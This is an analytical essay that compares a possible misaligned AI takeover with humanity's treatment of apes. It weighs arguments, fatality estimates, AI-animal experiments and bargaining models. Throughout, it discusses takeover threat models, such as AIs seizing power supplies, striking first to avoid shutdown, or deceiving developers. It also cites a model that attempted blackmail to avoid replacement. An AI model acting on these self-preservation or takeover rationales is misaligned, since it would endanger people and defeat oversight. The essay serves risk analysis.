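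How much an AI would give up by sparing humans also depends on how much else it has. Once it had spread to the other hundred billion or more stars of the galaxy, the light falling on one planet would be a tiny fraction of its energy. In its first months, it might have nothing beyond Earth, and the land and electricity that people use would be a large share of the total. A patient AI would compare the loss with everything it expected to own eventually, but an impatient one might not. If it valued each year 10 percent less than the year before, waiting a month would lose it just under 1 percent of everything it wanted, which is far more than it would give up for humans if they made up only a billionth of what it cared about.

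### Care for what?

In his answer to Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would end up caring slightly about something to do with humans. But he doubts that it would care about the people who already exist in a way that kept them alive.

He uses himself as an example. He might pay $5 to give every fish what it wanted, but not if the same $5 could instead change the fish so that they learned the meaning of friendship. His concern for the fish is real, but it includes his own ideas of a good life for a fish, which the fish never asked for. An AI with a slight interest in humans could likewise prefer to remake them, or to build something human-like that it enjoyed more, as a horse lover might switch to the artificial horse.

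*w* therefore has to measure the weight an AI gives to the survival of existing humans. Suppose an AI gives a weight of one in a billion to the existence of some human-like creatures. If creatures of its own design would satisfy that preference just as well, its weight on the survival of existing humans is zero. Soares would not count the replacements as survivors.

Caring about how individuals live doesn't necessarily help their species survive. One reader of the exchange wrote that he loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens. The American government treated its retired chimpanzees similarly, paying for comfortable sanctuaries where they don't breed.

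His other reply is that slight care may disappear as an AI becomes more capable and thinks its values through. In the essay, he writes that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts through this process, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. In the later discussion, someone who defended a similar view expected his own values to change in this way. He thought that on reflection he would probably see no reason to favour the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones who could replace them.

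Christiano replied that this is an unusual way to be kind. Most people who find that a creature hates their help will try something else, and they can always leave it alone. He doubted that humans would give up 99 percent of their kindness toward existing creatures if they had longer to think. Another participant added that an AI that started with some kindness would try to keep it while redesigning itself, because it would not want to become something it now found horrifying.

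In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." They argue that an AI that behaves nicely 95 percent of the time is not therefore 95 percent nice, because it may behave that way for reasons unrelated to kindness. This is a fair reason not to infer an AI's aims from its good behaviour, but it doesn't show that the AI has no kindness at all, and Christiano's argument requires only about one part in a billion of the right kind of care.

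Soares wrote that the exchange had made him a little more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them to its own taste instead of killing them. He is right that "it will care about us a bit" covers many outcomes that people would hate. But he has not shown that the right kind of care is rare enough to make extinction nearly certain, and he said he was not sure he would put his own confidence above 90 percent.

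### Estimates of how many would die

Several people have given numerical estimates of what would happen if misaligned AIs took over. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, first gave his in a comment on Soares's essay and later lowered them there. His latest estimates are in the organisation's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025).

| Who | When | Estimate, if misaligned AIs take over |
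|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | About 50% that billions die |
| Greenblatt | 2023 | 50% that more than 99% of people die, and about 33% that everyone does |
| Greenblatt | Later revision | 40% that more than half die, and 20% that more than 99% do |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | 25% that everyone dies, with about half of all people dying on average |

His definitions also changed, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In 2023 he did not count people as dead if the AI preserved their brains and later revived them. In 2025 he counted people as dead if an AI copied them into a computer against their will, or altered them so much that they were effectively someone else.

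In the 2025 estimate, Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or because somebody else would reward them for it. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AIs have a motive and it is enough. He also thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, enough for the AIs to devote over a thousandth of their resources to it, which would overcome most obstacles.

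After some further adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills everyone at 15 percent. The fighting during a takeover adds about 5 points, since a fairly weak AI might find mass killing the easiest way to win. AIs that actively want people dead, or want to change them beyond recognition, add about 4 more, for a total of roughly 25 percent.

All of these inputs are guesses, as Greenblatt says himself. The most important is the 85 percent, which one reader of the notes put at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader argued that getting an AI to care about actual humans, in a way that survives its becoming superintelligent, would take considerable success at alignment, and that developers who managed that would probably have prevented the takeover. If so, in most cases where AIs take over, developers will also have failed to make them care about humans. Greenblatt can reply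 that preventing a takeover requires an AI to accept human control, while sparing humans requires only a billionth of its concern, so an AI could easily care enough to spare humans without accepting their control.

Another respondent expects 89 percent of people to die on average after a takeover, because he thinks partial destruction is unlikely. In his view, people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back. If they failed to stop the AI early, they would lose, and the AI would kill the survivors to remove the threat. He compares this with airliner accidents, which usually kill nobody, though the fatal ones often kill everyone on board.

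What has happened to apes is evidence against this. Western chimpanzees and Grauer's gorillas have each lost more than half their numbers in recent decades, but neither has died out. When the stronger party isn't trying to exterminate anyone and loses interest as its victims become scarce, it usually destroys some of them but not all. The respondent would reply that apes never threatened their killers, whereas people might threaten an AI. Whether they would depends on how much resistance they could put up.

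### Why slight care has not stopped the apes' decline

Humans easily pass Christiano's test. The sunlight that reaches Earth is the same share of the Sun's output as $50,000 a year is of the world's income. People have spent an average of a thousand times that amount each year on orangutans alone, yet about 100,000 orangutans were lost in twenty years. This suggests that slight care is not enough to protect a weaker species.

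Part of the answer is that *w* > *c* is a rule about survival, and no great ape species has died out since people began protecting them. Slight care may have kept these species alive, as the rule predicts, without preventing large losses. That would be little comfort to humans, because an 80 percent decline, like the western chimpanzee's, would eliminate more than six billion of today's eight billion people.

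The weight could also be too small for the larger task of stopping the decline. The world spends far less than it would cost to guard western lowland gorillas as closely as the Virunga gorillas. But spending is a poor measure of how much people care when more money wouldn't reliably stop the decline. In the Virungas, money did help, and the sum was small. By the earlier guess at wages, the field staff there cost about $1.1 million a year, or one part in 100 million of world income, and the gorillas they guarded increased.

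The cost of sparing an ape depends heavily on who pays it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hunter earns $1,000 a year and could sell the meat of one gorilla for $50. For the world as a whole, $50 is less than one part in a trillion of a year's income, and almost any concern for gorillas outweighs it. For the hunter it is one part in 20, so he could care about gorillas more than most donors do and still shoot. To spare the gorilla, he would have to give its life a weight of more than 5 percent, about 100 million times the weight at which an AI would leave Earth its sunlight.

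People who care could in principle pay the hunter $60 to leave the gorilla alone, and everyone would be better off, but they would have to find him, check that he kept the bargain, pay him again next year, and do the same for every other hunter who could reach the forest. Some of those hunters feed militias that no government controls. Greenblatt similarly argues that organisations almost never do things that are cheap but very low on their list of priorities. Guards partly solve the problem because people can fund one payroll instead of making thousands of small bargains with hunters.

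Local costs and poor coordination explain the decline from hunting better than a lack of concern does. Land is different because leaving forest standing can cost a poor country a noticeable share of its income. Concern for apes is often too weak to outweigh that loss, as it was when Rwanda gave part of its gorilla park to farmers. Ebola doesn't fit the rule, since nobody chooses an outbreak and nobody could end one just by caring more.

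If a single AI acting as one agent cared as much about human survival as humanity does about the survival of apes, it would be less dangerous to humans than humanity has been to apes. It would have no equivalent of the poor hunters who kill apes. Any slight care it had for humans would affect how it used all its resources, and it could decide once to leave Earth alone and then do so.

Many competing AIs would be more like people. Christiano thinks that conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days could decide which AI wins, even if it makes no difference to the AIs as a group. Suppose one AI could keep Earth livable by pausing for a month, but a faster rival would use that month to take a tenth of the resources the first AI would otherwise have gained. The first AI would pause only if it valued human survival more than those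 lost resources, although the delay would reduce the resources of all the AIs together by about one part in 60 billion.

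## Would an AI's motives toward humans resemble ours toward apes?

Whether an AI would care about humans even slightly depends on where its motives come from. Human sympathy for apes may be a by-product of caring for children. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, writes that human children are exceptionally needy, and that humans evolved a much wider range of caregivers, including grandparents and unrelated adults, than other primates did. This care is often one-sided. A father doesn't bargain with his infant, because he treats the infant's interests as part of his own. People who readily look after other people's children might easily extend the same feeling to an orphaned gorilla.

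No AI has this history. Developers first train a language model to predict the next words in vast amounts of text, most of it written by people. They then train it further by reinforcing the answers and actions they prefer. The text contains much sympathy, including appeals on behalf of gorillas, but also recipes for veal and defences of conquest. An AI might pick up something like human attitudes toward weaker creatures from this text, and later training could strengthen or override them.

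### Does it help that people design AI?

Carlsmith's main objection to the comparison with apes is that people can steer the development of AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Developers can choose what a model learns from, test it before release, and retrain it if it behaves badly. If chimpanzees had had the same control over early humans, they would presumably have selected the ones that were fond of chimpanzees. People bred dogs from wolves in a similar way, and most dogs like people. But an AI might become clever enough to deceive its developers about what it wants, which dogs never did with their breeders.

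Carlsmith adds in a footnote that human control over AI may still be inadequate, and that the analogy between evolution and machine learning is "somewhat sobering". Evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Similarly, developers reinforce good behaviour without choosing the motive behind it. A model whose goal is people's welfare and a model whose only goal is to pass its tests may behave identically until the second no longer has to pass them. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, mentions a model that tried to blackmail an engineer about an affair to avoid being replaced. This happened in a safety test, and the developers had not trained the model to do it.

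Designing an AI's motives therefore helps humans most while they can still detect and correct bad ones. It helps less if developers mainly reward AI for finishing tasks, or if competition leaves them little time for testing. Having designed an AI no longer protects people once it can prevent them from retraining it.

### How language models treat animals

Questions about animals are one way to test how AI systems treat weaker creatures. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements, such as a speaker's praise for a new pigskin jacket. The models classified whether each statement was speciesist, meaning that it discriminates against animals because of their species, and whether it was morally acceptable or wrong. On average they called 86 percent of the statements speciesist but only 34 percent wrong. They condemned the use of animals for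 fur most often (49 percent) and for meat least often (28 percent), which roughly matches Western attitudes. Most people also see nothing wrong with leather shoes, so the low overall figure is not evidence that the models are unusually callous.

The researchers also gave seven models surveys that psychologists had given to people. The models expressed slightly less speciesism than people did, but were more likely to save one human instead of several animals. When a human and an animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for either species. When the animal was more capable, they tended to favour the animal, whereas most people in Caviola's earlier studies still favoured the human. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models weigh mental capacity rather than species itself. A superintelligence that kept this tendency might rank humans below itself. But the surveys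 were probably in the models' training data, so the answers may partly reflect that data.

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models act as travel agents that could search for activities and buy tickets. In one scenario, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and doesn't mention animals. The options include a bullfight, a flamenco show and a cathedral tour. The researchers wrote 13 such scenarios and varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, which gave 156 results for each model.

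An agent choosing at random would avoid the harmful options 65 percent of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 both scored 19 percent. However, the researchers had deliberately made a harmful option the best match for each request. A low score therefore shows only that a model gave the customer's apparent wishes more weight than the welfare of animals such as the bull in a bullfight, not that it favors harming them. Hunters in the ape meat trade likewise supply what customers want.

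The scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the instructions described the agent's employer as a travel company that valued people, animals and places, with Claude Opus 4.8 reaching 94 percent. The models could evidently take animals into account, but mostly did so when their instructions gave them a reason to. Their choices also varied widely between activities. They avoided the harmful options 83 percent of the time when asked for a dolphin swim in Hawaii, but only 1 percent of the time when asked for a marine park in Orlando. They tended to avoid activities whose effects on animals had received more public attention, although 13 scenarios are too few to establish this firmly.

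*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a simulation in which language-model agents had unequal authority over shared resources. It includes case studies of agents exploiting their power or misleading others. The weaker agents were all language models too, so the results may not carry over to people or animals.

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose judging an AI by how it treats less capable agents, but report no experiment. They imagine a household robot that shares a home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot is rewarded only for how well the household runs, so an observer could see whether it helps the others without being rewarded for it. But their formal criterion also requires the AI to control weaker agents and use them for its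 own ends, as humans do with animals, so a robot that was only kind would fail. An AI that passed would behave like humans, but it might still be unsafe for weaker agents.

None of these results is strong evidence about how an AI would behave if it had great power over humans. A model can learn which answers people approve of without caring about what they describe, and the travel experiment shows how much a short description of its employer can change its conduct. More basically, every model tested so far has been in a weak position. Developers can retrain or replace it, so even a model with bad motives would have reason to behave well if it understood this. Bad conduct in a test is therefore more informative than good conduct. A hunter's conduct toward apes can likewise change without any change in his attitude. He might leave a silverback alone when he has only a spear but shoot it once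 he has a gun.

### Would an AI identify with its makers?

*Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, is optimistic. Its author, who works with advanced AI, expects a sufficiently capable system with very broad knowledge to identify with humans. It would recognise them as its precursors, much as people identify somewhat with chimpanzees, and it would share memories with them through conversation. The author also expects such a system to want to preserve itself. If it saw humans as part of itself, its instinct for self-preservation would extend to them.

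The author does not claim that this would happen without careful design. Commenters objected that the analogy itself supports the opposite conclusion, because chimpanzees have few rights and people readily sacrifice the animals' welfare and habitat for other things. The author replied with the example of Jane Goodall, who spent her life studying and defending chimpanzees. A commenter answered that intelligence was not what made Goodall care, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists.

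The best answer offered is that people have limited attention and must choose a few things to care about, while a superintelligence could care about many more. This might reduce harms from neglect, but it would not remove conflicts over resources. A government deciding whether to clear a forest can know all about the apes in it and still want the land.

Another objection is that identifying with someone doesn't guarantee kindness. People identify with other people and still kill them, and some mothers kill their own children. The author replied that such a mother either isn't acting rationally or hasn't taken proper account of the child's life. This makes the theory very hard to refute, because any failure to protect someone can count as a failure to identify with them properly. One commenter concluded that identification is neither necessary nor sufficient for kindness. An AI could see humans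 as entirely separate and still value them, so developers should aim directly for an AI that values humans.

The analogy is also wrong about ancestry, because chimpanzees are not humans' precursors. Both species descend from a common ancestor that no longer exists, and humans' closer relatives, the other hominins, all died out. One commenter suggested that humans might be better compared to gods, because humans will create AI and try to pass on their values to it, but noted that gods have had limited success in getting people to do what they want.

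Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that empathy emerges because an agent can model others most efficiently with the same circuits it uses to model itself. On this view, an AI that cares about all sentient life may be easier to build than one that cares only about humans. But an agent can predict what a creature feels without caring about it, just as a good hunter predicts what a gorilla will do. And an AI that did care about all sentient life might not side with humans, because they slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals a year.

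### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in August 2025 that developers should build concern for people into AI instead of hoping that it emerges. He expects any smart AI to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that keeping such a system submissive would not work because it could manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants AI to have something like maternal instincts.

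Hinton doubts that a kind AI would remove its own kindness, as does one participant in the exchange between Soares and Christiano. He compares such an AI to a mother, and says most mothers would not switch off their concern for their children even if doing so made their lives easier (Zhao 2025). This is a good reason to expect real concern to last, but it assumes that developers have already created such concern, which Hinton admitted he did not know how to do.

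His critics disagree with different parts of the proposal:

- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, told Egan that it was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency.
- Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI, would prefer collaborative relationships between people and AI.
- The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie adds that simulated caring is no guarantee of how a machine will behave when its incentives change.
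- Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, called it a simplified version of his own proposal to hard-wire guardrails such as subservience and empathy, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

A machine might protect people reliably through some mechanism other than chemistry, so Thagard's point about chemistry is not decisive. The point about incentives is stronger, because nobody can yet check that an AI's concern would survive a large change in what it could gain. Li's objection would apply even if the proposal worked perfectly. A baby controls its mother only because she cares, and it eventually grows up. Gopnik writes that caregivers raise children to become independent and even to reject their parents' goals. Humans looked after by a superintelligence might never become independent, which would leave the gorilla problem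 unsolved.

In November 2025 Hinton said that work on his mother-child proposal had "not really" begun. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested a small version. In his simulated world, people become thirsty and ask for water, and a neural network must help them within two time steps. The network also earns rewards for a task of its own. A second network, the "mother", trains it to grade each action by its effect on people, and is then removed. An action that does no harm and leaves time to help gets 1, ignoring a request until it is too late gets 0.2, and giving someone poisoned water gets 0.

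Balogh compares two ways of using these grades. The first multiplies the value of each action to the network by its grade. Suppose, to simplify, that helping the thirsty person is worth 3 to the network, and that ignoring the request, which is graded 0.2, earns it some other reward. The network will ignore the person if that reward is above 15, because 0.2 times the reward is then more than 3. The second method is a veto, which forbids any action graded below one half when a better-graded one is available, however large the reward.

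The networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes when they had both the veto and protected learning. The veto is like a logging ban that a government keeps regardless of the price of timber.

But the experiment leaves out the hardest parts of Hinton's proposal. Balogh's design protects the veto from the network's later learning, and he has no general result on whether a network would choose to keep it. He also did not test a child more capable than its mother. The fixed grading system covers only 27 kinds of situation, but a superintelligence would face situations nobody had graded in advance.

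### Ants giving instructions to humans

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that even if developers built a superintelligence that sincerely tried to do what people want, people might still be unable to give it sensible instructions. It would have options that no human had imagined, and human concepts might not fit them. Since no human can give an example of such an option, he imagines ants that have somehow made humans serve them, and describes the results in seven fictional memoirs by humans.

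| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Nobody studies disease, and colonies collapse |
| Anything that brings the satisfaction of killing anteaters | Humans farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to kill them |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | Humans identify a deadly fungus but do nothing about it |
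| Study freely and inform the ants | Humans cannot explain infection to ants |
| Study freely and take actions that ants would recognise | Humans lead infected ants away but may not use a fungicide |
| Anything that leaves ant hills as they are | Humans spread through the galaxy to protect ants, which never leave Earth |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood | A council of humans guesses, and sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

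Several of these arrangements resemble real proposals for AI. Some researchers want an AI that only answers questions, like the humans who may only inform the ants. Others, including Russell, want an AI that is uncertain about human preferences and learns them from behaviour, which is roughly the council's job. Conitzer finds none of the arrangements fully satisfactory. Giving the humans more freedom lets them help more, but it leaves the ants with less influence over the decisions.

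He acknowledges that the comparison may exaggerate the gap. With language, culture and help from AI, people might learn to understand whatever a superintelligence could do, though he sees no good reason to be confident of this. He also thinks much depends on whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover what is right without being told, but people might not like the answer. In his example, the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually go extinct and to fill the universe with lizards.

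Our treatment of apes suggests that it is easier to know what is good for another species when basic needs are at stake. A vet who removes a snare from a mountain gorilla is almost certainly doing what is good for it, even though the gorilla didn't ask for help and can't understand the tranquilliser dart or the infected wound. It is much harder to know whether retired laboratory chimpanzees would rather have young than live comfortably without them, and nobody can ask them. Humans can describe what they want in far more detail than any ape, and language models have learned from many of those descriptions. An AI that cared about people would therefore have little trouble working out that they want to stay alive. It would have more trouble with choices that nobody had written about, such as whether people would want it to alter their minds so that they could understand the options.

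## Could humans bargain or resist where apes could not?

People can tell an AI what they want, offer something in return, and threaten to do damage if they don't get it. Apes can do very little of this. A chimpanzee can bite a farmer, but it can't promise to leave his maize alone in exchange for a patch of forest, and apes have never deterred a government from granting a logging concession. Humans might therefore do better under a superintelligence than apes have done under humans, but they might also do worse, because their ability to do damage would give it reasons to attack that apes never gave humans.

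### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) argues that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops, digging tunnels and looking for leaks inside walls. People can't take these services by force, because ants have to be alive to provide them. Grace is answering people who expect an AI to take whatever it wants and who sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. She argues that they are mostly wrong to imply that ants have nothing worth buying and that people could simply take it if they did.

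Grace estimates that a colony of ants could clean a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a carcass at roughly 70 grams a day, which is more than the 50 grams that the crumbs on the cafeteria floor might weigh.

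According to Grace, people can't make a deal with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or that they would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Even a crude message would be valuable, such as an offer to put a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle.

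Apes can bargain more than ants can, but less than humans. Captive chimpanzees learn to swap tokens for food, and wild macaques at a temple in Bali steal tourists' glasses and phones and return them in exchange for food. A bargain over land would require much more. Some West African farmers kill chimpanzees for raiding crops, and both would gain from an agreement about which fields the chimpanzees may enter. But nobody can explain the boundary to the chimpanzees, and no chimpanzee can commit the others to respecting it.

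Grace's argument shows that a huge difference in ability doesn't rule out trade, but it doesn't show that trade would last. Ants can do things people can't, and she concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually. Humans would then be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us. She adds that even a creature without skills can offer to move out of the way, which may be easier than killing it. The creature would need somewhere to go for that offer to be worth making.

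### When trade pays less than theft

Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. The reason is *comparative advantage*, which means being able to do a job while giving up less than the other party would. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Alice could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. The most she would pay is:

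highest price = Alice's hourly earnings × hours the job would take Alice

Greater ability can raise or lower this price. If Alice earned $10,000 an hour and still needed half an hour for the job, she would pay up to $5,000. If she earned $1,000 an hour but could finish the job in one second, she would pay at most 28 cents, and Betty could not live on that. Salib and Goldstein emphasise that a more capable AI gives up more valuable work whenever it does a chore itself. But it would probably also do chores much faster, and it could run more copies of itself. Grace (2026), in *AI*, describes AI as the industrialisation of cognitive labour, which until recently came almost entirely from human brains and was slow to scale up. As the supply of this labour grows, an hour of it is likely to be worth less.

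Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that some price benefits both sides, but that price may be too low to live on. The guarantee also depends on each side keeping what it owns. Betty keeps her house whether or not Alice hires her, because the law would stop Alice from taking it.

Suppose instead that an AI can take what it likes. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and needs someone to maintain its computers. As an example with invented figures, suppose a person does one repair a day and needs 20 kilowatt-hours of energy a day for food, heat and light, while a robot can do the same repair with 5 kilowatt-hours and two hours of computing time.

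| What the AI is short of | Primes it could find | Primes lost if a robot does the repair | Primes lost if a person does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 100 per hour | 200 | 0 |
| Energy | 10 per kilowatt-hour | 50 | 200 |

An AI short of computing time hires the person, because people don't need computer chips to stay alive. An AI short of energy uses a robot for the repair and takes the person's energy, which kills the person. With that energy the AI can find 200 more primes a day. The robot's repair uses energy that could have found 50, so the net gain is 150 primes a day.

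Salib and Goldstein accept this. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They also suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, though that would help only until it found uses for the extra energy.

### Why being dangerous cuts both ways

Theft is less attractive if the victim can fight back. While an AI still needed people to keep its machines running, workers could refuse to help, governments could cut off the electricity, and saboteurs could wreck the equipment.

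Salib and Goldstein illustrate why both sides might prefer a settlement. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

The same calculation works when the sides are unequal. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources, it would expect to get about 98 percent of them by fighting (0.99 × 0.99). It would do better to make peace if humans accepted a little less than 2 percent. Two percent of the Earth's land is slightly smaller than India, so it might be enough for a large human reserve.

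Such a settlement would be hard to maintain. An AI that kept getting stronger could come back later for the remaining 2 percent. People who had promised to leave it running could build a rival that obeyed them better, and that possibility is one of Soares's reasons for thinking a superintelligence would get rid of humans.

Animals that threatened people's livelihoods have often fared worse than apes. People exterminated wolves in Britain by about the eighteenth century and in nearly all of the United States outside Alaska by the mid-twentieth, with governments paying bounties for dead wolves. In Tasmania, farmers accused thylacines, which were striped marsupial predators, of killing sheep, and the government paid for more than 2,000 dead ones between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. No government ran a comparable campaign against gorillas, which did people much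 less harm.

An AI could remove the threat people pose to it without killing them, by taking over the chip factories and the power supply. People would then be nearly as harmless to it as gorillas are to us, but they would also have lost most of their bargaining power.

### Hawks and doves

A more hopeful argument from evolutionary biology is that species with conflicting aims mostly cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily there. People swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and they ignore most plankton. On this view, greater ability makes it easier to kill a rival, but also easier to avoid it or work with it, so a misaligned AI need not be more destructive than other powerful species.

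The Hawk-Dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith helped develop in the 1970s, explains why rivals often hold back. Two animals want something worth *V*. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its payoff by *C*. A "dove" makes threats but retreats from a real attack, and two doves get half of *V* each on average. The table shows the choosing animal's payoffs when *V* = 10 and *C* = 30.

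| Its choice | If the other plays hawk | If the other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (*V* − *C*) ÷ 2 = −10 | *V* = 10 |
| Dove | 0 | *V* ÷ 2 = 5 |

An animal that expects to face a hawk should retreat, because an injury would harm it more than the prize would benefit it. In a population of such animals, the share of hawks settles at *V* ÷ *C*, or one third. If there are more hawks than that, doves do better because they stay out of fights. If there are fewer, hawks do better because they mostly meet doves.

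But the payoff of −10 assumes that both animals are equally likely to win. If the stronger one wins with probability *p*, its payoff from a fight between two hawks is:

*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

When *p* is 99 percent, this comes to 9.6. The stronger animal then does better by attacking whatever the other does, since 9.6 is more than 0 and 10 is more than 5. With these values, this holds whenever it would win more than three quarters of fights. The weaker animal would lose 29.6 on average by fighting, so it should give way.

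Other assumptions of the hawk-dove game also fail when one side is much more powerful. The stable mixture of hawks and doves depends on all the animals coming from one population, where the winner of one fight may meet a better fighter in the next. An AI that had defeated humanity would not have to worry about a stronger human. A dove in the game can also leave unharmed and look for food elsewhere. Orangutans did something like this when they survived in swamps and highlands that people seldom entered. But if the prize is the land or sunlight that everyone lives on, a dove that retreats has nowhere else to go, and its payoff of 0 means death.

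Jellyfish and plankton are poor evidence about what an AI would do. People want little of what these creatures need, which is largely why they leave them alone, but a more capable agent would have uses for more things.

People could restore some of the balance by making a fight more harmful to the AI. If the AI lost 990 instead of 30 when defeated, attacking would always be its better choice only if it won more than 99 percent of fights. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. This would harm the AI even if it won, and would hurt people less because most ordinary computers don't need such chips. But the AI would have a reason to disable the system before doing anything else.

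### Legal rights for AIs

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think current law makes a fight more likely. An AI is its owner's property. If it develops goals of its own, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and the government will take the company's side. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, and not only at the company. They model the situation with these payoffs, counting a shutdown or forced retraining as an attack by humans:

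| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if both attack, each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, which differs from Hawk-Dove because even a side that expects an attack gains by fighting back. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, including chicken, another name for Hawk-Dove.

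Threatening to punish the AI would add little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise not to shut it down would not be credible, because humans would gain by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their property, as companies can. For example, an AI might agree to invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce a deal of that size but could not enforce a peace treaty, because if one side destroyed the other, there might be no court left.

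In one model of trade between humans and an AI, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals both have gained more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring. If the AI owned property, a court could also fine it for breaking the law. A New York court denied Tommy the chimpanzee's claim because he could not bear legal duties, but an AI presumably could.

However, the calculation depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But discounting also puts a ceiling on what all the deals together are worth. If each deal is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth:

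3 ÷ *r*

This is more than 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06 percent. An AI that makes one deal a day could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer trade, but one that makes one deal a month would have to discount it by less than 1 percent a year.

A more serious problem is that the model counts gains from trade repeatedly but gains from conquest only once, although an AI that had taken everything could go on producing things with it. Trade would beat conquest in the long run only if people kept contributing something that the AI could not replace using fewer resources, and an AI short of energy would find that keeping people used too much of it.

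Salib and Goldstein recognise that their proposal depends on human work keeping its value. They intend it for moderately powerful AIs, which could threaten humanity but could not be sure of winning. If the first candidates for legal rights were already much stronger than that, they write, "We are dead either way." They also recognise that a moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to become unbeatable. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and require them to record how they use computing power. These rules would work only if people could catch an AI trying to evade them.

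Some evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that trade can reduce conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. They also describe an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies were much closer in ability than humans and a superintelligence would be, and neither group could replace the other's labour with cheap machines.

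Even if AIs have legal rights, the model has two stable outcomes. Each side will trade if it expects the other to trade, and attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore favor granting the rights early, while people could still profit from controlling AIs completely, so that AIs would have reason to believe the offer was sincere.

### Many AIs under one law

The economist Robin Hanson's argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) depends less on humans having anything to sell. He argues that people should worry more about whether they and future robots share a law that keeps the peace than about whether they share values. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees choosing a country to live in, with few useful skills but with property that they need their neighbours to respect. Hanson thinks humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots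 use the same law among themselves. A robot that robbed a human would then weaken a law that protected its own property.

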